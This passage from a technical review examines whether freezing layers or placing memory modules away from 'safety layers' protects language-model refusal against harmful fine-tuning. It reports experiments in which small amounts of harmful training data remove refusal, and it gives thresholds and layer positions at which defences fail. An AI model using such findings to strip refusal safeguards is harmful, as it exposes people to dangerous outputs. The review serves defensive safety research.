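In the worked example, a small module outside the band was enough to cancel refusal. Lee and colleagues tested whether training on harmful data can also cancel refusal in real models. They froze every layer up to the recovery depth, which is the shallowest layer at which restoring an intact state brings refusal back. They then trained the remaining layers on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. After 100 such examples, all six models had almost stopped refusing. After five examples, Llama-3.1-8B still refused about as often as it had before training.

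### The design

This freeze protects more than SPPFT does because it starts at layer 0, which fixes the band's input as well as its weights. That guarantees premise 2, that a band with unchanged weights keeps computing the same thing, so the experiment tests premise 3, that the model then keeps refusing.

Lee and colleagues trained adapters in the unfrozen layers on between 5 and 100 harmful examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of requests and answers labelled for safety. They then tested the model on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. They ran each condition three times, with a new random draw of training examples and test requests each time.

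Each freeze had two controls. The first, training the same model on the same data with no freeze, showed whether the data would remove refusal. The second, the matched freeze, covered the same number of layers at the top of the network. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the main freeze covered layers 0 to 17 and the matched freeze covered layers 14 to 31.

The researchers scored every answer in two ways. An answer counted as a refusal if its first 400 characters contained a standard phrase such as "I cannot" or "I apologize" and the text was fluent. The detector Llama Guard 3 also classified each answer as safe or unsafe. The two scores usually agree, since a refusal is normally safe and a compliant answer to a harmful request is normally unsafe. But they disagreed on 9,653 of about 91,000 answers. In 8,917 of those, the model had not refused but Llama Guard rated the answer safe.

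### Results at 100 harmful examples

The original models refused 92% to 100% of the harmful requests. After training on 100 harmful examples with every layer up to the recovery depth frozen, they refused at most 4%.

The freezes were large, covering half of the layers in Tulu-3-8B and 40 of 48 in Yi-1.5-9B. In some runs on OLMo-2-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, the freeze stopped one or two layers short of the recovery depth, which left part of the identified region trainable. The other four models had no such gap but also lost refusal.

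Refusal also fell to between 0% and 1% with either freeze when Lee and colleagues trained all the weights in the unfrozen layers of Llama-3.1-8B, so adapters were not the reason for the loss. Freezing the lower layers did make the answers less harmful. Llama Guard rated 67% to 85% of them unsafe, compared with 96% to 98% under the matched freeze or no freeze. The matched freeze also made the harmful examples harder to learn, leaving the training loss at about 0.4 instead of about 0.15. Since refusal disappeared anyway, a model can evidently lose its refusals without learning the harmful data well.

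Freezing the bands that SPPFT freezes worked little better. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* published bands for four models, of which gemma-2b-it kept the most refusal. It refused 1% to 9% of requests without a freeze and 12% to 19% with its published band frozen. Freezing an equally wide band higher up gave 4% to 15%, and preserved more refusal than freezing the published band in one of the three runs. In Llama-2-7b-chat, freezing the higher band also preserved more refusal. The two freezes differed by only a few percentage points across all four models, so searching for the safety layers gave almost no benefit under this training.

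### How the damage moved

Measuring the recovery depth again after the freeze shows where the remaining layers had removed refusal. Lee and colleagues call the change relocation.

| Model | Layers frozen | Layers left to train | Recovery depth without the freeze | With the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 | 14 | 15 | 27–28 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–15 | 16 | 15 | 17 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 | 15 | 15–18 | 18 |
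| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 | 19 | 19 | 22–23 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 | 16 | 31 | 35–40 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 | 8 | 36–40 | 43 |

Some of this movement was unavoidable. Copying an intact state into a frozen layer changes nothing, because the state there is already intact. If training removes refusal at all, the new recovery depth must therefore lie above the frozen layers. In Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B it lay only two layers above them, which shows little more than that freezing failed to preserve refusal.

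The results for Llama-3.1-8B are more informative. Without a freeze, the damaged layers above layer 15 could not remove refusal by themselves. With layers 0 to 17 frozen, copying an intact state into layer 24 restored almost no refusal, because the seven layers above it had learned to turn an intact state into a compliant answer. Training had also changed those seven layers in the earlier runs, but they had not needed to remove refusal on their own because the lower layers were already passing them a damaged state.

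A recovery depth therefore shows where one round of training happened to do damage, though training could also do the same damage in other layers.

Lee and colleagues varied how many layers they froze in this model. Freezing layers 0 to 5 left the recovery depth at 15. Freezing layers 0 to 11, just below the original recovery depth, moved it to 18 in two of three runs. With layers 0 to 23 frozen it was about 29 or 30, and with layers 0 to 27 frozen it was 30 or deeper. Refusal was at most 1% in every case. As they froze more layers, compared with training without a freeze, the total size of the weight change fell to 55%, while the average change in each unfrozen matrix rose to 157%.

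The researchers got consistent results when they copied states in the opposite direction, from the Llama model trained with layers 0 to 17 frozen into the original model. The original model normally refused 93% to 95% of the requests in this test, but refusal fell to zero when the states were inserted at layer 28, 30 or 31. States from a model trained on harmless data left refusal between 70% and 85% at the same layers, so most of the effect came from how the harmful training had changed the states. Inserting the state at layer 12, within the frozen layers, changed nothing, as expected.

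These results contradict premise 3. The frozen layers gave the same output for the same prompt, and the layers above them learned to override it.

### How much harmful data freezing withstood

Freezing worked better against small amounts of harmful data. The next table shows the share of harmful requests each model refused after training only on a small number of harmful examples.

| Model | Harmful examples | No freeze | Frozen up to the recovery depth | Matched freeze |
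|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |

Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B give the best evidence that the position of the frozen layers matters. Both kept refusing nearly as often as before training, while the matched freeze did much worse. Yi-1.5-9B kept most of its refusals under both freezes, probably because each left only eight layers to train. Freezing only partly protected Qwen2.5-14B and Tulu-3-8B. OLMo-2-13B is missing because neither five nor ten harmful examples removed its refusals even without a freeze, so there was nothing for a freeze to prevent.

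A developer is more likely to find harmful examples scattered through useful data. Lee and colleagues therefore trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples, most of them ordinary instructions from Alpaca, and varied how many were harmful. Every column except the last shows refusal rates.

| Harmful examples out of 100 | No freeze | Layers 0–17 frozen | Matched freeze | Unsafe answers with layers 0–17 frozen |
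|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% | 8–16% |
| 15 | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% | 42–66% |
| 35 | 0–2% | 0–4% | 0–2% | 64–86% |

The protection was mostly gone by 15 harmful examples. With five, the frozen model resisted the damage whether those examples were the whole dataset or a twentieth of it, which suggests that their number matters more than their share. However, the five-example dataset also meant a much shorter training run, which could account for some of the resistance. The mixed datasets always had 100 examples, so the number and share of harmful examples rose together.

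The frozen model also learned most of what the ordinary examples taught the unfrozen one, as premise 4 requires. Lee and colleagues measured the loss on held-out reference answers. With five harmful examples in the mix, the loss fell from 1.94 to about 1.54 with the freeze and about 1.49 without it, so the frozen model achieved nearly 90% of the unfrozen model's improvement. The matched freeze, which trained layers 0 to 13, reached a lower loss than either, at about 1.36. In this test the lower layers were the most useful ones to train, but leaving them trainable did not improve refusal.

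Loss can overstate how much a model has learned. In a separate experiment with the same kind of data, the researchers repaired damaged models by removing part of each adapter's change. The repaired models kept 98% of the improvement in loss but only 28% of the improvement in how closely their written answers overlapped with the reference answers. The freeze could similarly limit improvement in the written answers, but Lee and colleagues report only the loss for it.

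### Accidental and deliberate harm

Freezing the layers up to the recovery depth could help a company that fine-tunes a model on customer conversations in which a few percent of the answers are harmful. It won't stop someone who wants to remove the refusals, because that person decides how many harmful examples to include. In Llama-3.1-8B, freezing stopped working at a low share of harmful examples, somewhere between 5% and 15%.

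Other protections that restrict weight changes have a similar weakness. *Safety Anchor* (2026) found that, in models from three families, such defences became markedly worse as the harmful share of the training data rose from 5% to 30%. It attributes this to redundancy, since many combinations of weights produce nearly the same behaviour and blocking some changes leaves others that have the same effect. The relocation in Llama-3.1-8B looks like an example of this.

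Filtering and freezing would complement each other for a company that can inspect the data. The freeze might withstand the few harmful examples that a filter misses. Models that keep learning are harder to protect, because five harmful examples could arrive in each of 20 updates. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned each model once, so their experiments don't show whether a freeze that protects a model during one update would keep damage from building up over many.

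### Training only the top or the bottom of the network

A developer who trusts placement might freeze more of the model. Lee and colleagues froze everything except a few layers at one end and trained on 100 harmful examples. The table gives results for four trainable layers, or two for Yi-1.5-9B.

| Model | Refused, top layers trained | Unsafe, top layers trained | Refused, bottom layers trained | Unsafe, bottom layers trained |
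|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–1% | 70–75% | 0–3% | 90–94% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–1% | 3–28% | 0–4% | 77–95% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10–16% | 4–12% | 5–14% | 50–84% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 57–69% | 1–3% | 1–3% | 78–94% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1–3% | 0–2% | 16–30% | 60–74% |
| Yi-1.5-9B (two layers) | 1–6% | 39–64% | 2–3% | 88–94% |

The bottom layers are clearly the worse ones to leave trainable. Training the bottom four removed most refusals in every model and made at least half of the answers unsafe. This is a problem for any freeze that covers only a middle band. The SPPFT bands begin at layer 6 or higher, which leaves the bottom four layers trainable, so training under SPPFT could make the same changes that removed refusals in this experiment.

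Training only the top four layers removed most refusals in five of the six models. The exception, OLMo-2-13B, still refused more than half of the requests. Of the other five, Tulu-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B still gave mostly safe answers, while Llama-3.1-8B gave mostly unsafe ones. Yi-1.5-9B gave many unsafe answers even with two trainable layers.

A single trainable layer at the top, with every other layer frozen, was enough to cut refusal to 11% or less in four models. In Llama-3.1-8B, where the adapter in that layer has only about 426,000 trainable parameters, 45% to 62% of the answers were unsafe. This experiment comes closest to the placement argument's other design, a frozen model with one small module away from the band.

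The two OLMo models are the exception. With one trainable layer at the top, OLMo-2-7B refused 66% to 73% of harmful requests and OLMo-2-13B refused 90% to 96%, and none of OLMo-2-13B's answers were unsafe in any run. Training one layer at the bottom weakened refusal more in both models, so the layer's position made a difference. The experiments don't explain why these models kept refusing most harmful requests. Both belong to the same family, and a developer working with another model could not have predicted from the other four that the top layer would be safe to train.

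### Answers that neither refuse nor help

The two scores differ because some answers contain none of the listed refusal phrases but also give an attacker no help. For example, when asked for a program to steal data from a company's database, the frozen Llama-3.1-8B only repeated the request and added that it was "highly illegal and unethical". This answer counts as a failure to refuse because it lacks a listed phrase.

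Answers that were neither refusals nor unsafe were much more common with a freeze. Lee and colleagues examined the 1,800 answers that the six models gave after training on 100 harmful examples with the layers up to the recovery depth frozen. They found 535 such answers, compared with 131 without the freeze. OLMo-2-13B gave 161 of the 535, and Llama-3.1-8B gave only 27. Two thirds of the 535 contained an explicit legal or ethical warning. The answers were fluent and usually on topic, with a median length of 55 words, so the freeze had not simply broken the models.

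Changes near the top may alter how an answer begins while the frozen layers below still represent the request as harmful. That would fit Weng and colleagues' finding that the late layers contribute most to refusal words. However, Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation, and one of their results does not fit it well. Tulu-3-8B gave more unsafe answers with one trainable layer at the top (51% to 61%) than with four (3% to 28%). If training fewer of the top layers changed only the wording, one trainable layer would more likely have led to fewer unsafe answers than four.

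For a developer who cares mainly about dangerous content, the refusal rate overstates the damage from training near the top. The unsafe rate could miss some harmful answers, because each model answered each request only once and always chose the most likely next token. Someone who asked several times, with some randomness in the answers, might get something more harmful. A cautious reading is that training near the top is usually less harmful than training near the bottom, though the difference varies greatly between models.

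### Why SPPFT did better in its original tests

Lee and colleagues attribute SPPFT's better results in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* to the training data. They say the original tests used ordinary instructions or backdoor data, whereas theirs used harmful requests and answers. But the original tests also included ordinary data with malicious examples mixed in, so their explanation is incomplete.

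One possible explanation is that harmless examples diluted the harmful ones. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) fine-tuned Llama3-8B without protection on 1,000 examples, mostly grade-school mathematics problems. Its harmful score, where higher is worse, was 2.2 when none of the examples were harmful, 16.2 when 10% were, 57.3 at 30% and 71.3 at 50%. The 10% mix contained 100 harmful examples, as many as Lee and colleagues' most severe test, but the other 900 seem to have prevented most of the damage. SPPFT's mixes stopped at 20%, so they may have put much less pressure on refusal than an entirely harmful dataset would.

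Dilution can't be the whole explanation, however. In Lee and colleagues' mixed data, 15% harmful examples were enough to make freezing fail in Llama-3.1-8B, a proportion within the range that SPPFT had tested. Without freezing, five harmful examples mixed with 95 from Alpaca made 78% to 94% of that model's answers unsafe, far more damage than *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* found with 100 harmful examples mixed with 900 mathematics problems. The kind of harmless data may matter, since Alpaca trains a model to follow all sorts of instructions and mathematics problems don't. The length of training and the size of each update may also matter.

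The mixed-data experiments also froze different layers in different models. Lee and colleagues used adapters above layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B, while SPPFT trained all the weights outside a middle band in four older models. The models and bands in the two papers match only in the test with 100% harmful data, which SPPFT's original evaluation did not include. Running the published bands on the original mixes, alongside a matched freeze, would settle most of the disagreement. Both sets of results indicate that a freeze can help when harmful data are scarce, but how scarce the data must be is still unknown.

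### Five checks for a protection

Lee and colleagues base five checks on the failures they saw. Some of these failures involved repairs, which are meant to restore refusal after harmful training.

1. Test the protection against someone who knows about it. Freezing ended at 0% refusal in such a test. So did a repair that removes the largest components of an adapter's change, although it had worked in four models under the original training conditions.
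2. Report the range of harmful data over which the protection works. "Freezing preserves refusal" is true of Llama-3.1-8B at five harmful examples and false at 100.
3. Count refusals of harmless requests. Adding the refusal direction back to Qwen2.5-14B looked like a complete repair until Lee and colleagues tried plainly harmless prompts, most of which the model also refused. Freezing passes this check in the mixed-data tests, where the frozen Llama model refused none of the harmless requests.
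4. Compare the protection with a control of the same size. A repair modelled on the published method Safe LoRA, which keeps the part of an update that fits the model's earlier alignment training, restored refusal after two attacks designed to defeat repair. Merely shrinking the update by the same amount worked equally well.
5. Give the developer some way to notice a failure. Lee and colleagues built a detector that looks for unusual patterns in an adapter's weights. Set to raise false alarms on about 5% of harmless adapters, it caught only three of 14 cases in which the repair had failed.

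The fourth check is the most useful for judging claims about location. The fifth is hard for freezing to pass. A developer who doesn't know how many harmful examples are in the data can't tell whether freezing has kept the model safe without testing its answers after every update.

Lee and colleagues moved the boundary through the whole range of positions only in Llama-3.1-8B. They left out Mistral-7B-Instruct because it refused only 16% to 18% of harmful requests before any training. All the harmful examples came from one collection, and no run used more than 100 of them. Every run trained the model to imitate written answers, and reinforcement learning might damage different layers.

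Lee and colleagues also trained only existing layers or adapters attached to them, so their results don't show how harmful examples would affect a memory layer. The examples might change only entries that other requests rarely use. Or they might change entries that many harmful requests share, in which case one small table could do what the single top layer did in Llama-3.1-8B.

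## Where adapters and memory layers are placed

How much a harmful example can disturb a memory layer depends on which entries the training method changes and where the layer sits. Developers have mostly put memory layers near the middle of the network because they learn well there, but researchers have also located refusal in the middle of several models. The evidence on learning suggests that developers could move a memory layer towards the output with little loss in learning. Nobody seems to have measured whether updating a memory layer at any position weakens refusal.

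### How sparse memory finetuning works

Lin and colleagues start from a model with a million-entry memory layer. For each token, the layer must find the 32 keys closest to the token's query. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* made this practical by building every key from two halves, so that two lists of 1,024 half-keys combine into about a million keys. The layer splits the query in two, finds the 32 best matches in each list, and picks the best 32 of the 1,024 pairs they form. This requires comparisons with only 2,048 half-keys instead of a million whole keys.

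A single token reads few entries, but a batch of training text can read anywhere from a thousand to a million. Some of those entries help with grammar or broad subject matter, so changing all of them would disturb unrelated text. Sparse memory finetuning tries to change only the entries that are specific to the new material:

1. Before any new training, run 1,000 batches of ordinary pretraining text through the model and record how many of the batches read each entry.
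2. For each batch of new text, count how many times it reads each entry.
3. Give every entry a score, which is high if the new batch reads the entry often and ordinary text seldom does.
4. Change the value vectors of the t highest-scoring entries, and nothing else in the model.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the next batch.

The score comes from document search, where it goes by the name TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency). A search engine uses it to find the words that are typical of one document and rare in others. Here, for entry i,

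score(i) = (c(i) / C) × ln[(B + 1) / (n(i) + 1)]

where c(i) is the number of times the new batch reads the entry, C is the batch's total number of reads, B is the number of background batches and n(i) is the number of those that read the entry.

With 1,000 background batches, the logarithm is ln(1001/901), or about 0.11, for an entry that 900 of them read, and ln(1001/6), or about 5.12, for an entry that only five read. The new batch would have to read the common entry about 49 times as often as the rare one for the two to score equally.

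### How much it forgets

In the experiment with 1,000 trivia facts, sparse memory finetuning changed 500 memory entries per batch. The model's score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of questions, fell by 11%, compared with 71% for LoRA and 89% for full fine-tuning. In a second experiment, the model learned from paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, and sparse memory finetuning changed 10,000 entries per batch. The model again learned as much as it did with the other methods and forgot less.

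Part of the advantage might come from the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, because Lin and colleagues used a simpler one for the memory layers than for the other methods. But the memory layers still led to less forgetting when all the methods used the same optimiser.

In Lin and colleagues' experiments, how much the model forgot depended heavily on which entries in the memory layer they trained, not just on having the layer. When they trained every entry that a batch read, the model learned about as much but forgot more. It also forgot more when they picked entries by the raw number of reads, without the logarithm, and the difference grew when they changed fewer entries. They did not vary the position of the layer.

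They also measured how many entries a fact occupies by counting those the model reads for every paraphrase of the fact and for the matching question. They usually found between 100 and 500. In two of their three worked examples, changing only 25 of these entries was enough for the model to answer correctly.

Most released chat models have no memory layer, so a developer would have to add one. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*. They replaced the feedforward networks in three layers with memory layers, then trained the new memories on general assistant conversations until the model worked again. The modified model learned trivia facts within a few hundred steps, and its mathematical ability declined less than it did with full fine-tuning.

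A team with some of the same members then tried keeping the feedforward networks and adding the memory's output to the networks' output. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained both versions of the same Qwen model on 60,000 questions from medical exams. They measured forgetting with trivia questions and perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is a rescaled form of the loss. A value of 13 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens.

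| Method | Medical exam | Wikipedia perplexity (lower is better) | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 13.1 | 25.6% |
| Memory replaces feedforward networks | 35.4% | 16.6 | 17.9% |
| Memory added to feedforward networks | 36.9% | 12.7 | 25.2% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 15.5 | 19.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 18.9 | 16.3% |

Adding memory caused almost no forgetting but raised the exam score only about half as much as LoRA did. Replacing the feedforward networks did more harm than LoRA, and the model learned less.

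The two memory rows use a scoring rule that Gupta and colleagues tested as an alternative to TF-IDF. It compares an entry's share of all reads in the new batch with its share in the background, whereas TF-IDF counts only how many background batches read the entry at all. With TF-IDF, the added memory gained 0.2 points on the exam, or 2.5 points when training could also adjust how strongly the memory's output counts. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the choice of rule depends on which kind of forgetting matters more to the developer.

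The memory-layer updates were sparse at each training step, changing at most 512 of the 16,384 entries in each of three layers, or about 1.4 million parameters in total. Different batches select different entries, so the full run could change all 44 million parameters in the three tables, compared with about 9 million in the LoRA adapter.

### Where the modules sit

Lin and colleagues put their memory layer at layer 12 of 22, and the only reason they give is that it is in the middle. They follow *Memory Layers at Scale*, whose basic model replaces the middle feedforward network with a memory layer. Its improved model has three memory layers, centred on the middle and spaced several layers apart.

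Goyal and colleagues chose layers 8, 12 and 16 of the 24 in Qwen2.5-0.5B. They credit this choice to an analysis by Lin and colleagues, but the published comparison that includes those three layers is in *Memory Layers at Scale*, where the set ranked second. Gupta and colleagues used layers 6, 12 and 18, without explaining the wider spacing.

Developers usually place LoRA adapters throughout the model. Lin and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues both attached them to all the attention and feedforward matrices when comparing them with memory layers, as did many of the fine-tuning experiments on safety. Adapters placed this way always change the effective weights of whichever band of layers computes refusal, so a developer who wanted to follow the placement argument would have to depart from normal practice.

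Some recent designs confine learning or memory to chosen layers. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSeek's Engram, a table in which the model looks up entries using the last two or three tokens of text. The table holds stock phrases and names such as "Alexander the Great". In a 30-layer model with 27 billion parameters, the Engram modules sit at layers 2 and 15. An early lookup means the model doesn't need several layers to work out which person or thing a string of tokens refers to. At a later lookup, the model can make better use of context when deciding how much to rely on the table. The model learns the table during pretraining, and Cheng and colleagues do not update it afterwards.

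Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built a model that takes a training step after every thousand or so tokens of a long text, storing some of what it has just read in its weights. The model returns to its original weights before each new text. These steps change only feedforward networks in the last quarter of the layers. Each of those layers also has a second feedforward network that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

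They chose to update the last quarter of the layers to save computation. The backward pass starts at the output and can stop at the lowest layer being trained, so training the top of a network takes less computation than training the middle. In a 24-layer model, updating only the last one or three layers stored too little of a long text. Updating the last six was enough, and updating the last 12 worked about equally well. They did not try updating a group of layers in the middle.

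Learning can instead be confined to one type of matrix. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) also trains a model on the text it is given, but changes only the query matrices, which help determine which earlier tokens each token draws on. The model can then keep using the results it has stored for earlier tokens. If training changed the other attention matrices too, the model would have to reprocess the entire text at each step. For a text of 100,000 tokens, one step would take as much compute as generating about 120,000 tokens. Every attention layer has query matrices, so this restriction alone does not keep learning out of a safety band.

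| Design | Layers that hold the module | Layers in model | Relative depth | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, memory | 12 | 22 | 0.55 | Middle of the model |
| Goyal and colleagues, memory | 8, 12, 16 | 24 | 0.33, 0.50, 0.67 | An earlier comparison |
| Gupta and colleagues, memory | 6, 12, 18 | 24 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 | None |
| Engram | 2, 15 | 30 | 0.07, 0.50 | Early lookup, later context |
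| Tandon and colleagues | Last quarter | 24 | 0.79–1.00 | Storage against computation |
| Usual LoRA practice | All | Any | Up to 1.00 | – |

### How these positions compare with refusal

None of the reasons in the table concerns safety, yet most of the memory layers are in or near the range where researchers have found refusal, which runs from about 0.13 to 0.81 depending on the model and the measurement. A memory at 0.55 would be above the bands that SPPFT freezes in the Llama models. By Lee and colleagues' measure, it would be close to the average recovery depth of Llama-3.1-8B (0.53) and well below that of Yi-1.5-9B (0.81).

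The closest models by family are Qwen2.5-7B, for which Li and colleagues' scaling test gave a relative depth of 0.64, and Qwen2.5-14B, which had a recovery depth of 0.65. If the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B is similar, two of the three memory layers in each retrofit lie inside the region that Lee and colleagues would freeze, which runs from the bottom of the network to the recovery depth. This is only a guess, because nobody has located refusal in the 0.5B model and depths vary widely between models.

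The overlap may have a common explanation. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* suggests that a memory works best when its input is more abstract than the raw tokens and there are layers above it to process what it retrieves. Refusing a harmful request plausibly has the same requirements, because the model has to work out what the request means before judging it harmful, and then needs more layers to turn that judgement into a refusal.

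Adding a memory layer could weaken refusal before the model learns anything new. To add theirs, Goyal and colleagues discarded three feedforward networks from the middle of a chat model. Siu and colleagues traced the refusal direction in four other models and found that long runs of feedforward networks in the lower half helped write it. Training the new memories on assistant conversations restores fluent text but may not restore the discarded networks' contribution to refusal. Gupta and colleagues prefer a version that leaves the original networks in place and starts the memory at a hundredth of its full strength, which should disturb refusal less at first.

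The three memory layers in the improved model in *Memory Layers at Scale* share one table, so changing an entry affects the model at all three depths. If a safety band lies between these layers, a developer can't confine the change to one side of it. Gupta and colleagues gave each layer its own table, which avoids this problem.

A large memory can also shift the computation in the layers around it. Cheng and colleagues compared the internal states of their 27-billion-parameter Engram model with those of a matching model without Engram. The states at layer 5 of the Engram model were most like those at about layer 12 of the other model. If refusal also moved to earlier layers, protecting the band of layers identified in a model without the memory would protect the wrong layers in a model with it. Both models had only been pretrained, so neither had any trained refusal to look for.

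### What moving a memory layer would cost

Premise 4 of the placement argument is that a module outside the band can still learn what its developers want it to learn. Several groups have compared positions for memory layers, but they all trained for a long time on a large body of text. None tested adding a few facts to a finished model.

*Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* tried each position in a six-layer model. Perplexity without a memory was 23.0.

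| Layer with the memory | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 21.5 | 20.7 | 20.4 | 20.1 | 19.8 | 20.3 |

The best position was the fifth layer, at a relative depth of 0.83. Moving the memory to the very top kept 84% of the improvement, but moving it to the bottom kept less than half. The paper calls the best position "intermediate", though the same relative depth in a deeper network would be well above the middle.

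*Memory Layers at Scale* compared different sets of positions for memory layers in a larger model, whose middle layer is layer 12. The table gives the loss on the answers to two sets of factual questions and on general text.

| Memory layers | TriviaQA | NaturalQuestions | General text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8.34 | 12.13 | 2.11 |
| 8, 12, 16 | 7.64 | 11.79 | 2.07 |
| 12, 16, 20 | 7.54 | 11.60 | 2.08 |
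| 4, 12, 20 | 7.20 | 11.32 | 2.06 |
| 5, 8, 11, 14, 17, 21 | 7.73 | 11.79 | 2.11 |

Layers spaced widely around the middle did best. Moving three layers from 8, 12 and 16 to 12, 16 and 20 hardly changed the loss on general text and slightly lowered the loss on both sets of questions. But every set of three includes layer 12, and the set of six has layers on either side of it, so the comparison can't show what a developer would lose by placing none in the middle.

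The most useful test is Apple's *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues, 2025), which froze a 35-layer model with 160 million parameters and trained only a bank of memory blocks, each for a different topic. The model fetches the block that matches the input text and uses it to widen its feedforward networks. The study compared spreading the same number of memory parameters over all 35 layers with confining them to the first, middle or last ten. An earlier study had located factual knowledge mainly in the middle layers, which might have suggested that placing the memories there would work best.

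| Position of the memory | Questions needing specific knowledge | Atomic numbers of elements | Wikipedia perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 34.1% | 1.7% | 17.2 |
| All layers | 36.8% | 14.4% | 16.0 |
| First ten | 34.9% | 2.5% | 16.6 |
| Middle ten | 35.4% | 1.7% | 16.5 |
| Last ten | 36.8% | 20.3% | 16.1 |

Memories in the last ten layers worked as well as memories spread over the whole network, while memories in the middle ten improved specific knowledge about half as much. The difference was largest for atomic numbers. The model gave the correct number for about 24 of 118 elements with memories in the last ten layers and for two with memories in the middle ten, which was no better than with no memories at all. As in Hase and colleagues' work on editing, the layers where researchers had located facts were not the best place to add new ones.

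This is good evidence for premise 4 because the original model was frozen, as it would be in a product that keeps learning. The evidence is limited, though, because the model was very small and had no assistant training, and the memories were trained on about 275 billion tokens. A company adding last week's news would train on far fewer tokens, and another position might work better in that case.

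Engram, by contrast, works best in an early layer. Cheng and colleagues tried a single module at each layer of a 12-layer model. It helped most at layer 2, where it lowered the loss from 1.808 to 1.770, and helped less the deeper they placed it. The difference probably arises because the memories serve different purposes. Engram recognises strings of tokens, which ordinary models do in their first few layers, so a lookup in a later layer comes after the model has already done that work. Moving Engram above a middle safety band would therefore lose part of its benefit. If it stays at layer 2, any later update to its table could alter the input to all the layers that mediate refusal.

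Moving the other memories up has a much smaller downside than moving them down. When they are moved up, the safety band still receives its original input as the model processes the prompt. But Weng and colleagues found that the top of the network contributes most to refusal words, and in Lee and colleagues' experiments, training only the top few layers on harmful data removed most refusals in five of six models. A late memory layer may therefore learn facts well and still be able to override a refusal.

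The same applies to the model that learns while it reads. It learns only in the last quarter of the network, from whatever text a user supplies. Tandon and colleagues tested models trained only on web pages and books, which had no refusal training that this learning could undo.

### What an update might do to refusal

All these papers measure learning and forgetting by facts, language modelling and skills such as mathematics, and none measures refusal. Low forgetting on trivia doesn't show that refusal is preserved, since a model can keep its knowledge but stop refusing harmful requests. The Qwen retrofits would be convenient to test first, because the original model is already a chat assistant. Researchers could count its refusals before adding the memory, after the memory's first training, and after training on the new task.

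Until someone does this, we can only infer the effect on refusal from the scoring rule. Suppose that some entries in a memory layer serve mainly to produce refusals. Ordinary web text contains few refusals, so these entries would resemble the rare entry in the earlier example, with a logarithm of about 5.12. If sparse memory finetuning used a batch of sports results, the model would probably never read these entries, so their score would be zero and they would not change, which would protect refusal. If it used a batch of harmful requests with harmful answers, the model would read them often, and the rule would put them near the top of the list to change, leaving refusal exposed.

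Training on harmless conversations could also be a risk. Lin and colleagues' background text consists of web pages, which lack the template tokens that chat models place around each message. The background text would rarely activate memory entries that respond to those tokens, so any chat data would favour them for updating. Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal at those tokens. If the memory holds some of that signal, this training might change it.

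Adding a small sample of refusals to the background text would give only partial protection. If a developer added 100 batches of refused requests and all of them read the entry, its logarithm would fall from 5.12 to ln(1101/106), or about 2.34, which is still more than 20 times the value for the common entry. With 1,000 such batches, it would fall to about 0.69. Entries that matter for just one kind of harmful request would get less protection, because few of the added batches would read them.

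Lin and colleagues' test of different backgrounds is a further reason for caution. When they replaced the web text with NaturalQuestions, the questions whose answers they wanted the model to keep, the model forgot roughly as much as before. They suggest that preserving an ability fully might require giving more weight to every entry the model reads for any example of that ability. The choice of background still matters, since the model forgot much more when they used the new trivia facts as the background.

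Gupta and colleagues took their background from OpenAssistant, a collection of assistant conversations. It probably contains more refusals than web pages, and its conversational form should make entries for chat-like text look less rare. They did not examine whether this choice of background affects safety.

A developer could go further and prevent training from changing any entry the layer reads when the model refuses. This would resemble freezing safety neurons and have the same weakness. The layer's output is a weighted average of all the entries it reads for a token, so training could still change the unprotected entries among them to push the output against the refusal direction.

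## Protections that do not depend on which layer is trained

A developer could also block that push directly by preventing the module from writing to the residual stream along the refusal directions, which would make the module's position matter less. Other protections leave the module unconstrained and instead control the training data or change how the model originally learned to be safe. If any one of these protections is good enough alone, placement adds little. Published studies compare them with ordinary adapters and with one another, but not with freezing a band of layers, so they can't yet be ranked against placement.

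### Limiting the direction of an update

*RefusalGuard* freezes the whole model and trains small modules that edit the residual stream at chosen layers. A module replaces the stream h with h + Δ(h), where Δ(h) is a learned edit of low rank. Before training, the method finds a few perpendicular directions that carry refusal at each of these layers. Its analysis of Llama-3.1-8B uses four. If the columns of a matrix B are these directions, each of length 1, then P = BBᵀ extracts the part of any vector that lies along them. Training minimises

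task loss + λ × average of |PΔ(h)|²

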